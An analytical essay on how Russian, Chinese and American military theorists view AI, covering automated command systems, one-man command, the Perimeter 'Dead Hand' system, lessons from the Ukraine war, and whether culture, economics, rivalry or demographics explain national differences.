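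The gloomiest assumption is that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack only if enough of its own weapons would survive to strike back. If it hides 100 mobile missile launchers in forests and an enemy can find 40, the enemy has to expect retaliation from the other 60. If AI searches satellite images well enough to find 95, only five are left, and missile defences might stop what they fire. Russian authors worry about such a disarming strike, and about a "decapitating" one against the leadership. They also see uses for AI in Russia's own early warning and nuclear command, and in cyber operations against an opponent's weak points.

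In Russian thinking, sovereignty extends to the "information space", the networks and media through which ideas reach the population, and the state should defend this space against foreigners and control it at home. One author, Andrei Ilnitsky, wrote in 2022 of weapons that destroy mental activity on a mass scale. A country that depends on foreign AI would be exposed to such attacks and could lose its standing as a great power. This reasoning is awkward for Russia, which, as Puranen and Kukkola point out, relies more and more on Chinese technology.

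### A new tool for the present kind of war

Puranen and Kukkola conclude that most Russian thought still belongs to the age of informatised war. The Russian writers they read add AI to their existing theories of information warfare, asymmetry and deterrence, and look less far ahead than Chinese theorists. They give AI a supporting role in command and rarely endorse the merging of officer and machine that Chinese writers call hybrid intelligence.

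Mainstream Russian writers also say little about how AI might change the organisation of armies. This puts them close to Jia and Wang, the Beijing scholars who doubt that AI brings a new form of war.

Puranen and Kukkola suggest that the Russian texts may be gloomier than the Chinese ones because the two countries are in different positions. Chinese theorists hope to leap past the United States, while Russian theorists have a nuclear balance and an inherited great-power rank to protect. The Russian assumptions about strategic stability and sovereignty are largely about how Russia might lose them.

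Their conclusion is a judgement about emphasis, and some of the evidence points the other way. Burenok thinks AI could change "the whole essence of power confrontation between states", which suggests he sees it as more than a tool. Zysk describes a combination of fear that NATO will get ahead and hope that AI will narrow the gap in military capability and lift the whole economy. Presidential speeches convey more of that hope than military journals do.

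### Official policy

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. China had published its national AI plan six weeks earlier, and the researcher Julien Nocetti, cited by Puranen and Kukkola, suggests that Putin was responding to the plan.

In October 2019 Russia adopted a national AI strategy running to 2030, which defines AI as technology that can imitate human thinking and perform intellectual tasks at least as well as people. According to Bhardwaj, Sberbank drew up the strategy, which may help explain why officials first presented AI as a matter of science and economic growth. In 2020 Putin also called AI a military priority, needed to counter American and NATO advantages. In the February 2024 update, the government describes AI as essential to technological independence, sovereignty and information security, much as the military theorists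 do.

The Defence Ministry adopted its own concept for using AI in the armed forces in 2022. Zysk notes that many Russian documents in this field are classified, so outsiders often know that a policy exists without knowing what it requires. She infers the priorities partly from spending, and they include command and control, precision and nuclear weapons, unmanned vehicles, air defence, electronic warfare, and influence operations.

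In 2021, officials also declared AI a priority of the next state armament programme, the long-term plan for buying weapons. Puranen and Kukkola give the programme's dates as 2027 to 2033, but in June 2025 Putin was discussing one for 2027 to 2036. He also said at the time that Russia was forming a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in its Military Strategy* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko promised 5 per cent of state research funding for AI and 15 per cent for other research that uses it. One of the main purposes of the funding was to solve applied military problems.

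Russian diplomats say that losing meaningful human control over autonomous weapons is unacceptable. They add that nobody can define "meaningful" without politicising it, and they oppose any binding treaty that would ban such weapons. In July 2022 they told the United Nations that autonomous weapons could reduce mistakes, because machines do not panic or seek revenge, and could spare civilians by being more accurate. Zysk finds the argument about civilians shallow, given Russia's attacks on Ukrainian civilians. Russia's ethics code for AI, approved in 2021, consists of recommendations and covers only civilian uses. Like the United States, Russia does not define how much human control is required, but the Pentagon has at least published a procedure for approving these weapons.

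### The return of the big war

In the decade before 2022, many Russian theorists moved away from the idea that armed struggle is the core of war. They wrote about subversion, "controlled chaos" and psychological pressure, and some argued that information could have effects comparable to those of conventional or even nuclear weapons. The armed forces never fully adopted this view and continued to prepare for limited high-technology wars and nuclear deterrence.

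The invasion of Ukraine, which was supposed to be short, became a long war between large armies. A 2025 article in *Military Thought* called it a "watershed war" because it contradicted earlier theory. Jonsson (2026), in *A new face of war*, finds that Russian strategists again value attrition and the defence of fixed positions, after favouring manoeuvre before the war. They think drones and satellites have made the battlefield transparent. A general who gathers 200 tanks for a breakthrough now has to assume that the enemy will see them and strike before they move.

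Jonsson reports that Russian strategists hope to break this deadlock and restore manoeuvre with drones, AI and better networks that can concentrate fire on the enemy far behind the front. This is Ogarkov's reconnaissance-strike complex with newer technology. According to Zysk, Putin had already asked for something similar after the first year of fighting. He wanted drones for scouting, finding targets and striking them, all linked in one reconnaissance network whose information would reach every soldier.

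Russia's official doctrine has changed less than its discussion of intellectualisation and robotisation. In *Moscow's views of the war of tomorrow*, Monaghan (2026) finds formal doctrine unchanged and considers the adaptations from Ukraine tactical. He describes Russia preparing for full mobilisation and a global war against the United States, which would open with waves of missile strikes. Russia is rebuilding large ground formations and modernising its nuclear forces for such a war.

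Theorists have drawn different lessons from the fighting. Some cite the enormous losses as proof that conventional force has become futile, and argue more strongly than before for indirect methods. Others want autonomous drones in huge numbers. Yuri Baluyevsky, who headed the General Staff from 2004 to 2008, and the Moscow defence analyst Ruslan Pukhov accept that a "drone revolution" has taken place but attribute it mainly to cheap components and better networks. In *The Digital War Is the New Reality*, they write that AI will also be important but will probably remain secondary for a long time.

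## Who decides in Russia's automated command?

Under Russian service regulations, the commander alone makes the decisions in a headquarters, and computers are there to help him. Most Russian military writers want to keep this arrangement when AI is added to those computers. The same literature also contains forecasts of robots that will choose and attack targets on their own, so Russian theory encourages machine decisions in weapons while limiting them in command posts.

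### What an automated control system does

*Russia Is Accelerating Its Own Link-Everything Network*, a Defense One report, quotes the Russian military encyclopedia, which defines an automated control system (ASU) as one that automates command functions such as the "collection, processing, storage and delivery of information". *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a network of workstations, software and equipment at every level of command. These display the situation, pass on orders and warnings, and keep a record of the battle.

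A simplified artillery example, with invented numbers, shows the steps.

1. A drone crew reports an enemy strongpoint whose trenches cover 6 hectares. The system already holds a map, the weather, and the position and ammunition of every battery.
2. The software finds the strongpoint in a table of priorities, below rocket launchers and above lorries, and checks which batteries are in range.
3. Another table gives 150 shells as the number needed to suppress a hectare of trench, so the strongpoint needs 900 (6 × 150).
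4. A battery of six guns, each firing five shells a minute, would take 30 minutes. Three batteries would take ten. The commander sees both options and how many shells each battery would have left.
5. He picks one, changes it or rejects both, and the system sends out his order.

Every answer the computer gives comes from a table that somebody wrote in advance. Puranen and Kukkola describe the most developed ASUs as expert systems, programs that apply fixed rules and do not learn. If the enemy covers his trenches with concrete, the computer will still propose 900 shells.

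A learning system could compare its forecasts with drone footage of the results. After 50 strikes, it might calculate that covered trenches need 240 shells per hectare and raise its proposal to 1,440 shells. Burenok distinguishes AI from an ASU by this ability to adapt. An engineer could also correct the table, but only after someone noticed the error.

The system could also learn something false. If the enemy lit fires in abandoned trenches to fake heavy damage, the system might lower its estimate without any officer approving the new figure. In the article Fink reviewed, Burenok warns that letting even "the most perfect system" plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is a "very risky path".

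### One-man command and planning by norms

Under the principle of *edinonachalie* (единоначалие), or one-man command, a Russian commander has full authority over his subordinates and is personally responsible to the state for everything his unit does. He hears his staff's advice and then decides alone.

After the 1917 revolution, the Bolsheviks distrusted the officers they had inherited from the tsar's army, so they paired them with political commissars who had to agree to their orders. Soviet leaders dropped and revived this dual command more than once before returning to one-man command in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad. In China's armed forces, commissars still share authority with commanders.

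One-man command does not rule out delegation, because a battalion commander is also the sole commander of his battalion. But a Russian superior usually prescribes much of the method as well as the aim. The American captain who left her bridge to secure a ford would have had less freedom to do so in a Russian brigade.

Russian officers also plan with calculated norms, like the 150 shells per hectare in the example. Soviet staffs worked out such figures from Second World War battles and later exercises. Other norms cover how long a battalion takes to deploy from the march and how far a division can advance in a day. Norms let a small staff produce a plan quickly and let a superior check the arithmetic. They also suit computers well, because the planners have already turned much of their judgement into formulas.

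These two habits make AI more attractive as an assistant than as a partner. Software can do the calculations for a whole headquarters without reducing the commander's authority. Chinese-style hybrid intelligence would make it unclear who had made a decision, and one-man command depends on knowing that. This may be part of the reason Russian authors seldom endorse merging human and machine. Puranen and Kukkola do not make this argument, but they describe Russian thinking about AI in general as more traditional than Chinese thinking, and suggest that Cold War ideas may still be influential.

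### Forecasts for the commander

Russian military publications describe AI as an "intelligent component" added to the ASU. According to CSIS, it would mainly forecast how a battle will go, including how far and how fast an attack will advance and how many losses to expect. The staff would use these forecasts to develop alternative plans for both sides. The commander might learn, for example, that crossing a river should gain 12 km with 300 casualties, while following the main road should gain 20 km with 700. He would still have to decide whether the extra 8 km are worth 400 more casualties.

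CNAS (2024) likewise describes the Russian Defence Ministry's view of AI as a tool for analysing data and an aid to operators and commanders.

However, CNA, an American research organisation close to the US Navy, wrote in 2021 that the ministry expects future systems to detect targets and distribute missile strikes "without human intervention", according to Defense One. Matching missiles to targets is a job for the commander's staff. With such a system, the commander in the strongpoint example would learn of the bombardment after it had begun.

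CNA was reporting a hope for an unspecified future. The claim is easier to believe for air defence than for a ground offensive, because a commander facing a salvo of cruise missiles has little time to compare plans. In a 2019 test, Russian forces linked an S-400 battery's radar and missiles to a Pantsir short-range system and, according to state media, shot down dozens of cruise missiles in a simulated attack on Crimea.

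### The centre in Moscow and the unified information space

The National Defence Management Centre in Moscow is at the top of the system. It became operational on 1 December 2014, according to Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. Duty officers there monitor the armed forces around the clock, with separate sections for the nuclear forces, military operations and everyday activity. The centre also has supercomputers that staff use to analyse the political and military situation and try to forecast it. CNA thought AI could help the centre's staff collect and analyse information, so here too it would assist human decision-makers.

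The planned "unified information space" would give all headquarters the same data. Today, an army brigade and an air-defence regiment might each spot the same enemy column and mark it on separate maps. A headquarters that receives both reports may count two columns and send twice the force needed. In the shared system, the column would have one entry, which everyone with permission could read and update.

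Like the American joint network, such a system could give more power to those at either the top or the bottom of the chain of command. Much depends on who has permission to change an entry or assign a target, and Russian tradition favours senior officers.

The ministry is still far from building it. It has spent about two decades setting standards for terminology, software and equipment, but CSIS finds no complete ASU working at the tactical level. Developers often start work without knowing what users need, because the ministry collects requirements from many organisations on paper questionnaires and has not made clear who is responsible for the data.

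### What the war in Ukraine did to the plan

Russia's earlier attempt to bring digital command to the front, the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, did badly. Russia used it in the 2016 Kavkaz exercise and had it in production by 2018, but later field reports described unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and poor resistance to jamming.

Soldiers improvised instead, with drone teams streaming their video and coordinating attacks over Discord, a chat service for video gamers. The Russian authorities cut off their own troops when they banned Discord in 2024, but many kept using it through software that hides a user's location.

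Civilian developers supplied a better system, Glaz/Groza, a pair of programs that entered front-line trials around early 2024. A drone operator using Glaz places the crosshair on a target and clicks once. The coordinates appear on a teammate's tablet, where Groza calculates the range and angle of fire from stored artillery tables. A fire direction officer sends these to the guns. When the first shell lands, the operator marks the spot and Groza works out the correction. CSIS reports that this cuts the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes.

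Groza does the same sort of arithmetic as a traditional ASU, so planning by calculation has survived the war, but the decision has moved down to a drone crew and a junior officer. The sequence does not require a senior commander's approval, although he may have set the priorities beforehand. He could not approve every strike anyway. Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's unmanned forces, says they hit roughly 300 targets a day, so a single headquarters authorising them all would face a new decision about every five minutes, day and night.

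Central control has returned in another form. In 2025 the ministry began collecting drone footage in a database that ties each video to the operator's personal number. This lets instructors follow each operator's performance and makes it harder for operators to report false successes.

That matters because false reports are a serious weakness of centralised command. ISW found that micromanagement and a culture of fear among officers had held back Russia's efforts to centralise control. An officer who expects punishment for failure has good reason to claim he has captured a village when he has not. An ASU will then use false figures, even if its calculations are correct. Video helps expose false reports, but only about things a drone can see.

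### Autonomous weapons, assisted headquarters

Puranen and Kukkola find that Russian writers forecast fully autonomous robots that adapt to new conditions and resist manipulation. The same literature gives AI only a modest role in command. These views seem inconsistent, but there are reasons for holding both.

Burenok points out that a weapon has a narrower task than a commander. Engineers can show a drone thousands of pictures and count how often it recognises a tank, but they have no such test for a decision to attack tonight or wait for reinforcements. Burenok thinks it makes "no sense" to build a military AI with as wide a range of abilities as a person.

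Russian specialists' ratings of their own technology show the same pattern. On a readiness scale from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in use), CSIS reports that they put AI for images and sound at 6 to 9 and AI for language at only 1 to 3. Headquarters work depends largely on language, since preparing, presenting and approving documents takes up more than 55 per cent of commanders' time when they plan and conduct operations.

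Some of the Russian caution may therefore come from weak software rather than principle. CSIS expects civilian engineers to adapt commercial language models for military use, which could quickly raise the low rating. If an officer can then get a usable draft order in seconds, he will be tempted to sign it with few changes, even though the formal rule would still be that he decides.

One-man command also helps reconcile the two views. A robot is a weapon that a commander orders into battle, so its choice between two tanks does not compete with his authority the way a machine's choice of plan would.

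That distinction works for a single weapon on a short mission but less well for a swarm. Suppose a commander sends 200 autonomous drones to attack artillery in a district for two hours. The drones decide among themselves where to search and how many should go after each gun, a job the staff and the ASU did in the strongpoint example. If most of them chase decoys, the attack fails because of many choices the commander did not make, though he would still answer for the result.

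### Perimeter and the "Dead Hand"

Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, is a Soviet-era system for ordering a nuclear counter-attack after an enemy has killed the leadership or cut it off. The evidence is contradictory on whether it would start a nuclear war by itself, though the press often presents it that way. The Moscow Times' *Putin Announces Nuclear Attack-Proof Command Post* (2020), for instance, cites reports that it would "automatically trigger" missile launches.

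The best-documented part is the command missile. According to Missilery.info, a government decree of 30 August 1974 assigned its development to Yuzhnoye, a design bureau in what is now the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile carried a powerful radio transmitter instead of a warhead. In flight, it would send launch orders to nuclear missiles across the Soviet Union, even if the enemy had destroyed the usual communications.

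The Soviet leadership wanted a backup in case a warhead hit Moscow while they were still deciding whether to launch, leaving nobody to give the order. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes an interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, who described how little time they would have. He said that satellites would detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact and that radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before. The leaders could then take ten minutes to decide. The order would reach the launch sites in 13 seconds, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. These steps would take 673 of the 840 seconds between radar confirmation and impact, and the leaders' decision would account for 600 of them.

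The former officials disagreed about what would happen then. Korobushin said in December 1992 that sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure would launch the command missiles, with "no need for anyone to push a button". He added that the system was switched off and that someone would activate it only in a crisis.

Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues in September 1993 that his team had designed this trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it. Surikov said Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, who had described the trigger as real nine months before Surikov gave this account.

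Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that General Andrian Danilevich also said the Soviets had stopped work on automatic systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable, but several interviewees said the trigger had entered service. All of them were speaking from memory, and the accounts from Korobushin and Surikov survive as interviewers' notes, not recordings.

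The journalist Nicholas Thompson gave a third version in *Wired* in 2009, quoted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). A high official first has to switch Perimeter on. The system then checks its sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, and after that its links to the General Staff. If those links are dead, it passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, according to the passage quoted in *The Doomsday Machine* (2009), a student's blog post.

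On this account, Perimeter is semi-automatic. Fixed rules determine whether the country is under nuclear attack and its leaders are out of contact, and if so, a person launches the command missiles. It is unclear how much choice that person would have. He might have standing orders to launch once the conditions were met, and then only his disobedience could prevent the launch.

Russian officers say people remain in control today. According to Knowt's *Russian thinking on AI integration*, a set of study notes on a 2023 European Leadership Network report, Colonel General Sergei Karakayev calls the delivery of launch orders "automated", meaning that it needs human input, but not "automatic". Karakayev, who commands the Strategic Rocket Forces, also rejects the idea that AI will replace the duty crews. These notes are second-hand, and a commander has obvious reasons to offer reassurance.

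Perimeter still appears to exist. According to Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, the news agency Interfax reported on an interview with Viktor Yesin, a retired general who led the main staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, under a headline stating that Perimeter had been modernised. The details of the modernisation are not public. Samuel Bendett, an analyst quoted by Fox News, takes the system's survival as a sign that Russia prefers semi-automatic control to full automation. That is plausible, but it assumes that Thompson's version is correct.

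Claims that AI now runs Perimeter are rumour, but analysts at CNAS think Russia is likely to use AI somewhere in nuclear command, and CNA lists early warning among the uses of AI that interest the Russian military. In early warning, AI could influence a launch without having any authority over it. A president with ten minutes to decide would have to rely largely on software to tell whether the missiles on the screen were real.

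## Do culture, economics, geopolitics and shrinking populations explain the differences?

All three armed forces want more machines, and their military writers differ mostly over how machines will change command. Many Chinese theorists want officers and AI to decide together, most Russian theorists want headquarters software that only assists officers, and American policy requires a commander who answers for the result. Analysts usually attribute such differences to culture, money, great-power rivalry or a shortage of young people.

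A good explanation has to fit the dates when each country took up military AI and account for countries that had the same motive but behaved differently. Even then, it may be only partial. For example, a general who is short of soldiers has a strong reason to buy robots, but he still has to decide whether an officer or a computer should direct them.

### Culture: three armies and one technology

The best-known argument that culture explains such differences concerns an earlier technology. *The Culture of Military Innovation* (Adamsky, 2010) compares how Soviet, American and Israeli officers took up precision weapons and the sensors and computers that guided them. The three militaries had similar equipment but changed their ideas about war at different times. Soviet theorists described a new kind of war before their own forces could fight it. The Americans built the equipment for about a decade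 without rethinking war, and the Israelis were the first to use it in battle but the last to develop a theory.

The American work began as a response to the Soviet Union's numerical advantage. In 1978 DARPA combined its research on precision weapons in a project called Assault Breaker, which aimed to destroy the later waves of a Soviet tank attack before they reached the front. According to the book's American chapter, *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, most defence officials saw the new weapons as a way to make existing forces more effective.

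Soviet officers drew a bigger conclusion from the same tests. They combined what they read about American weapons with their own 1930s theory of deep attacks to develop the idea of the reconnaissance-strike complex. The chapter *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* notes that the Soviet military dictionary listed this as a "foreign term", which credited the Americans with an idea they had not yet had.

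The CIA translated much of this Soviet writing, including articles from a classified journal, but American intelligence still forecast that no new technology, or combination of technologies, would revolutionise war in the foreseeable future. In 1988 a working group led by Andrew Marshall and Charles Wolf compared the American and Soviet approaches. Americans asked whether a particular innovation would work, what it would cost and when it would be ready. Soviet writers assumed that whole families of technology would arrive eventually, and asked how war would change.

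Adamsky attributes the difference to culture. He contrasts an American "engineering approach", in which planners look for a technical solution to a specific problem, with a more collective and hierarchical Russian society. According to the summary of his book in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Book Review* (2010), Soviet theorists also tended to see war as a series of revolutionary cycles, in keeping with the Marxist theory of stages. An officer trained to think this way will look for a revolution when he hears about microchips, while other officers may see only a more accurate bomb.

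The historian Azar Gat objects that American and NATO planners were already developing doctrines for deep strikes in the 1970s, so the West was thinking about the new technology at the same time as the Soviets. Adamsky finds this persuasive, but replies that Western planners treated the weapons as a force multiplier and drew no larger conclusions about organisation or the nature of war. His case therefore depends less on who started first than on how deeply each side thought, which is harder to measure.

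China's response to AI fits Adamsky's Soviet pattern well. In a June 2017 article for *The Strategy Bridge*, Kania thought a traditional PLA maxim, "technology determines tactics", could make the PLA more willing to experiment with AI and invent theories for it. PLA authors were already writing about intelligentisation in 2015 and 2016, when the PLA's experiments had barely begun.

Russia does not fit the cultural explanation well. Its theorists inherited the Soviet tradition, yet most of them now treat AI as an addition to existing forces, much as Americans treated precision weapons in Adamsky's account. If national culture had made Russians quick to recognize military revolutions in the 1970s, they should have announced an AI revolution in warfare before China did.

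The change in official doctrine may explain why they did not. Puranen and Kukkola point out that Russian scholars lost the Marxist account of war when the Soviet Union collapsed, and had to look for other ways to classify war. The Chinese Communist Party kept its own version of the Marxist account. Years of training in an official theory seem to explain better than national character who declares a new stage of war.

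The American record fits Adamsky's pattern only in part. The theory of hyperwar went well beyond what the available machines could do, which is the reverse of the pattern. But a retired general and a businessman wrote that theory, and the Pentagon itself began with Project Maven, a tool for a specific problem with drone video.

### Habits of command

Culture explains views of command better if it means the working habits of a particular armed force. General James Rainey, then head of US Army Futures Command, gives the American view in a foreword to Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie (2025), *Human, Machine, War*. He counts the army's people, especially its sergeants, among its main advantages, along with mission command, its decentralised way of carrying out orders. He wants machines to take on risk and work so that people can exercise judgement and decide when to use lethal force. An army that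 believes its junior leaders are better than the enemy's has a reason to let them keep making decisions, and mission command already gives them the authority to do so.

Russia's principle of one-man command favours software that advises the commander over software that shares his decisions. In China, the Party reserves the most important decisions for its own leaders. Kania writes that PLA commanders have been reluctant to delegate, and that computer networks have made this worse by letting senior officers bypass intermediate commanders and direct small units themselves, a practice known as "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥).

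Kania suggested that AI might appeal to the PLA as a way around its problems with personnel quality. She also thought the PLA might worry less than the Americans about keeping humans in the loop. Later PLA publications give this forecast only limited support, because most authors want people to keep making the larger decisions. Adamsky finds that Soviet theorists also expected new technology to strengthen central control, so the wish for such control is not peculiar to China.

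Command habits change slowly, so they cannot explain a sudden shift in policy. The American armed forces had the same tradition of delegation when Robert Work set limits on machine authority in 2016 and when they considered going beyond those limits in their targeting doctrine in April 2026. A shared culture also cannot explain why PLA authors disagree about how much to delegate. Of the usual explanations, command habits best account for where each country starts, but they are a poor guide to how far it will move under pressure.

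### Economics: who can afford what

The economic argument is that poorer countries want AI because they expect it to provide military power for less money. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) gives these figures for military spending in 2025. The figures for China and Russia are estimates.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2025 | $954 billion | $336 billion | $190 billion |
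| Share of GDP | 3.1% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| Real change since 2016 | +11% | +62% | +96% |
| Share of world spending | 33% | 12% | 6.6% |

American military spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine. The fall will probably be brief, as Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *SIPRI global military spending rise continues*. Comparisons in dollars understate what Russia and China can buy, because soldiers and weapons cost less there.

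Even so, Russia cannot match the United States weapon for weapon. Based on the table, its economy is about a twelfth the size of the American one. If Russia spent 3.1 per cent of its GDP on its armed forces, as the United States does, its military budget would be only about $79 billion (190 × 3.1 ÷ 7.5). Its current spending is already a strain. Fakti.bg's *Putin signs Russia's record military budget* reports that defence will take 17.15 trillion roubles in 2027, or 35.2 per cent of all federal spending, while social spending falls by 7 per cent.

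Cheap weapons do appeal to Russia. According to SIPRI, Russia began buying large numbers of cheaper weapons as the war in Ukraine turned into one of attrition. Drones have partly made up for lost aircraft and armoured vehicles. But sanctions now force Russia to obtain many electronic components from or through countries that do not apply them, often at higher prices.

But poverty explains Russia's interest in drones better than its interest in letting them choose targets. Russia could save money by replacing a lost helicopter with hundreds of small drones that soldiers fly by remote control. Autonomy would make each drone more expensive, because it requires a processor, software and testing. The extra expense is worthwhile only if autonomy lets one soldier direct several drones or lets a drone finish its attack after the enemy has jammed the radio link.

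China has a different economic motive. It accounts for more than a quarter of world manufacturing, compared with roughly a sixth for the United States and about 2 per cent or less for Russia, and it can make cheap drones in quantities no rival can easily match. It is also not desperate to save money. Its military spending stayed at about 1.7 per cent of GDP throughout the past decade, so it could spend much more if its leaders wished.

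Even the United States, which has the largest military budget, wants cheaper machines, and this was part of the appeal of mosaic warfare. Because rich and poor countries share this motive, it cannot explain much of the difference between them.

### Chips and investment

AI funding is even more uneven than defence spending. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's funding, so the true gap is smaller. Russia attracts very little private investment in AI.

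The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. It imposed much broader controls on technology exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. China and Russia have both obtained some restricted chips through intermediaries.

A shortage of chips could limit AI in headquarters more than AI in weapons. A drone can recognise a lorry with a small program running on a processor like a mobile phone's. A large language model that drafts orders for a whole army needs far more computing power, usually in a data centre. This would help explain why Russian specialists rate their software for images so much higher than their software for language, and why they expect less from AI in command.

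The timing does not fit that explanation well. Burenok argued in 2021, before the toughest restrictions on Russia, that weapons are easier to automate than command. China is also a counterexample, because its theorists have remained the most ambitious about AI in command despite the American controls.

The Soviet Union is a stronger counterexample. Its theorists led the world in thinking about precision warfare, but Adamsky finds that it never had the economic capacity to put their ideas into practice. Ogarkov wrote in the mid-1980s that there were not yet enough of the new weapons to change how the forces were organised. When the General Staff asked for more money, Mikhail Gorbachev's government refused. The economy determined how much of the theory the Soviet Union could apply, but it did not stop officers from developing the theory or make them favour a particular role for the commander.

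### Geopolitics: measuring themselves against Washington

Puranen and Kukkola favor rivalry as the explanation. They find that Chinese and Russian theorists both fear falling behind the United States and use American networks such as CJADC2 as their benchmark. They expect that Beijing and Moscow would probably change their views on military AI if Washington changed its own. They also think each country's history and position among the great powers may influence its theorists more than a common opponent does.

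The dates fit well for China. PLA analysts closely followed the Third Offset Strategy, which Washington launched in late 2014. In January 2016 Pang Hongliang of China's National Defence University published an article in the PLA's newspaper on the dawn of an "intelligentised" military revolution. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about two months later, which sped up China's existing interest in military AI.

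Some of the ideas in Chinese thinking also came from America. Kania reports that PLA thinkers studied Deep Green, a DARPA programme of the 2000s that aimed to build software to predict how a battle might develop and help the commander assess his options as events changed. The Chinese plan for commanders to test options in simulation is similar, so it is hard to attribute to a uniquely Chinese view of command.

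Puranen and Kukkola suggest that Chinese texts may be more hopeful than Russian ones because of the two countries' positions. China is rising fast, and its military spending has grown more than five times as fast as America's since 2016. The United States still spent 2.8 times as much as China on its military in 2025, down from 3.2 times the year before, partly because new US aid for Ukraine ended. Liu Guozhi, the general who compared AI to overtaking on a bend, also warned that "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Russia has more to lose from upheaval, above all its nuclear balance with the United States.

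Nuclear weapons complicate this explanation. Russia and the United States each stockpile roughly 4,000 warheads, while estimates for China in 2025 were around 600. If AI helps an attacker find hidden missiles, the country with the smaller force should worry more. Chinese theorists should therefore write about this danger at least as much as Russian theorists do. Perhaps they do so in classified work or a separate nuclear literature. If not, their hopes of catching up must matter more to them than their present vulnerability.

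Fear does not reliably make theorists cautious either. Adamsky recounts that in the early 1980s, Warsaw Pact defence ministers considered new Western conventional weapons even more ominous than the earlier arrival of nuclear ones, and Soviet officers responded with a revolutionary theory of war. Most Russian theorists today share that fear but do not proclaim a revolution in warfare.

The United States is the leading power, and Work was already worried about its rivals in 2016, but Americans also produced the most radical definition of machine war. The country therefore does not fit a simple division between hopeful challengers and fearful defenders. Each of the three countries can justify almost any AI programme by pointing to the other two.

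Rivalry thus explains a good deal about why each country wants military AI and when it began to invest. It explains much less about the role each country gives human commanders. Soviet leaders faced the same American missiles whether they gave Perimeter an automatic trigger or kept a person in the bunker. A threat that leaves ten minutes for a decision is a reason to automate it, but an automated system might act on a false alarm.

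### Population: an army with fewer recruits

In August 2018 Allen and Husain argued in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine that autonomy would weaken the link between manpower and military power. Planners have traditionally estimated a country's military potential by counting the people fit to serve. That count becomes less informative if machines take over much of the analysis and fighting. A small, rich state could attract engineers, buy technology and send out ships with almost no crew. Allen and Husain cited Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as small countries that already had outsized influence, although at the time it came more from money, media and hired forces than from autonomous weapons.

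Allen and Husain's reasoning gives China a reason for concern, because a country with so many people loses a military advantage if numbers stop mattering. They thought large rivals could still benefit by adding autonomy to ageing equipment, and mentioned that China had been converting fighter jets from the 1950s and 1960s into drones for years. They did not argue that Russia and China want robots because their populations are shrinking.

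China's population fell by 3.39 million in 2025 to about 1.405 billion, according to Caixin Global's *China's Population Decline Accelerates as Births Hit Modern-Era Low in 2025* (2026). The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* records 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths that year. China had 851 million people aged 16 to 59, 6.6 million fewer than a year earlier (as calculated in BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026)). The United States has roughly 220 million people of working age and Russia about 95 million, using the wider international definition of 15 to 64.

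The PLA's interest in AI predates the fall in China's total population, which began in 2022, some seven years after PLA officers started writing about intelligentisation. Demographics could still have influenced them, because the number of people of working age had been falling since about 2012 and planners could have foreseen the wider decline. But armies recruit mainly from people in their late teens and twenties, and the shortage in that age group is still to come.

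The table compares recent peaks in births with the latest figures from the three national statistical services. It does not account for migration or early deaths.

| Country | Recent peak in births | When those children turn 18 | Latest annual births | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.3 million (2007) | 2025 | 3.6 million (2025) | 16% |
| Russia | 1.9 million (2014) | 2032 | 1.2 million (2024) | 37% |
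| China | 18 million (2016) | 2034 | 7.9 million (2025) | 56% |

The number of 18-year-olds will fall by far the most steeply in China, but it peaks first in the United States. If countries wanted military AI mainly because they were short of recruits, American planners would have had the most urgent reason to start in the mid-2020s, and Chinese planners could have waited another decade.

China could also fill its ranks with far fewer births. The PLA has about two million members. If they served for five years on average, it would need 400,000 recruits a year. That is one in 40 of the roughly 16 million Chinese born in 2008, who turn 18 in 2026, and one in 20 of the children born in 2025. The PLA may well struggle to attract enough engineers, or to justify the deaths of only children to their parents, but those problems concern skills and politics more than the number of young people.

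### Russia's losses and America's recruits

The population argument fits Russia better at first. When the Defence Ministry adopted its concepts for military robots in 2014, the men turning 18 had been born in the 1990s, when births were low. Conscripts were scarce, which made robots attractive. But the number of Russians turning 18 has risen since about 2018, and official interest in robots and AI has still grown.

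The war in Ukraine is hard to reconcile with the idea that Russia wants robots to save scarce men. By the end of 2025, the Russian news site Mediazona and the BBC had identified more than 150,000 dead Russian soldiers by name from obituaries and other public records. That is a minimum, because many deaths leave no public trace. Western estimates of killed and wounded together were around 1.2 million. These are much less certain because they rely partly on intelligence and battlefield claims, and can count a man twice if he is wounded twice.

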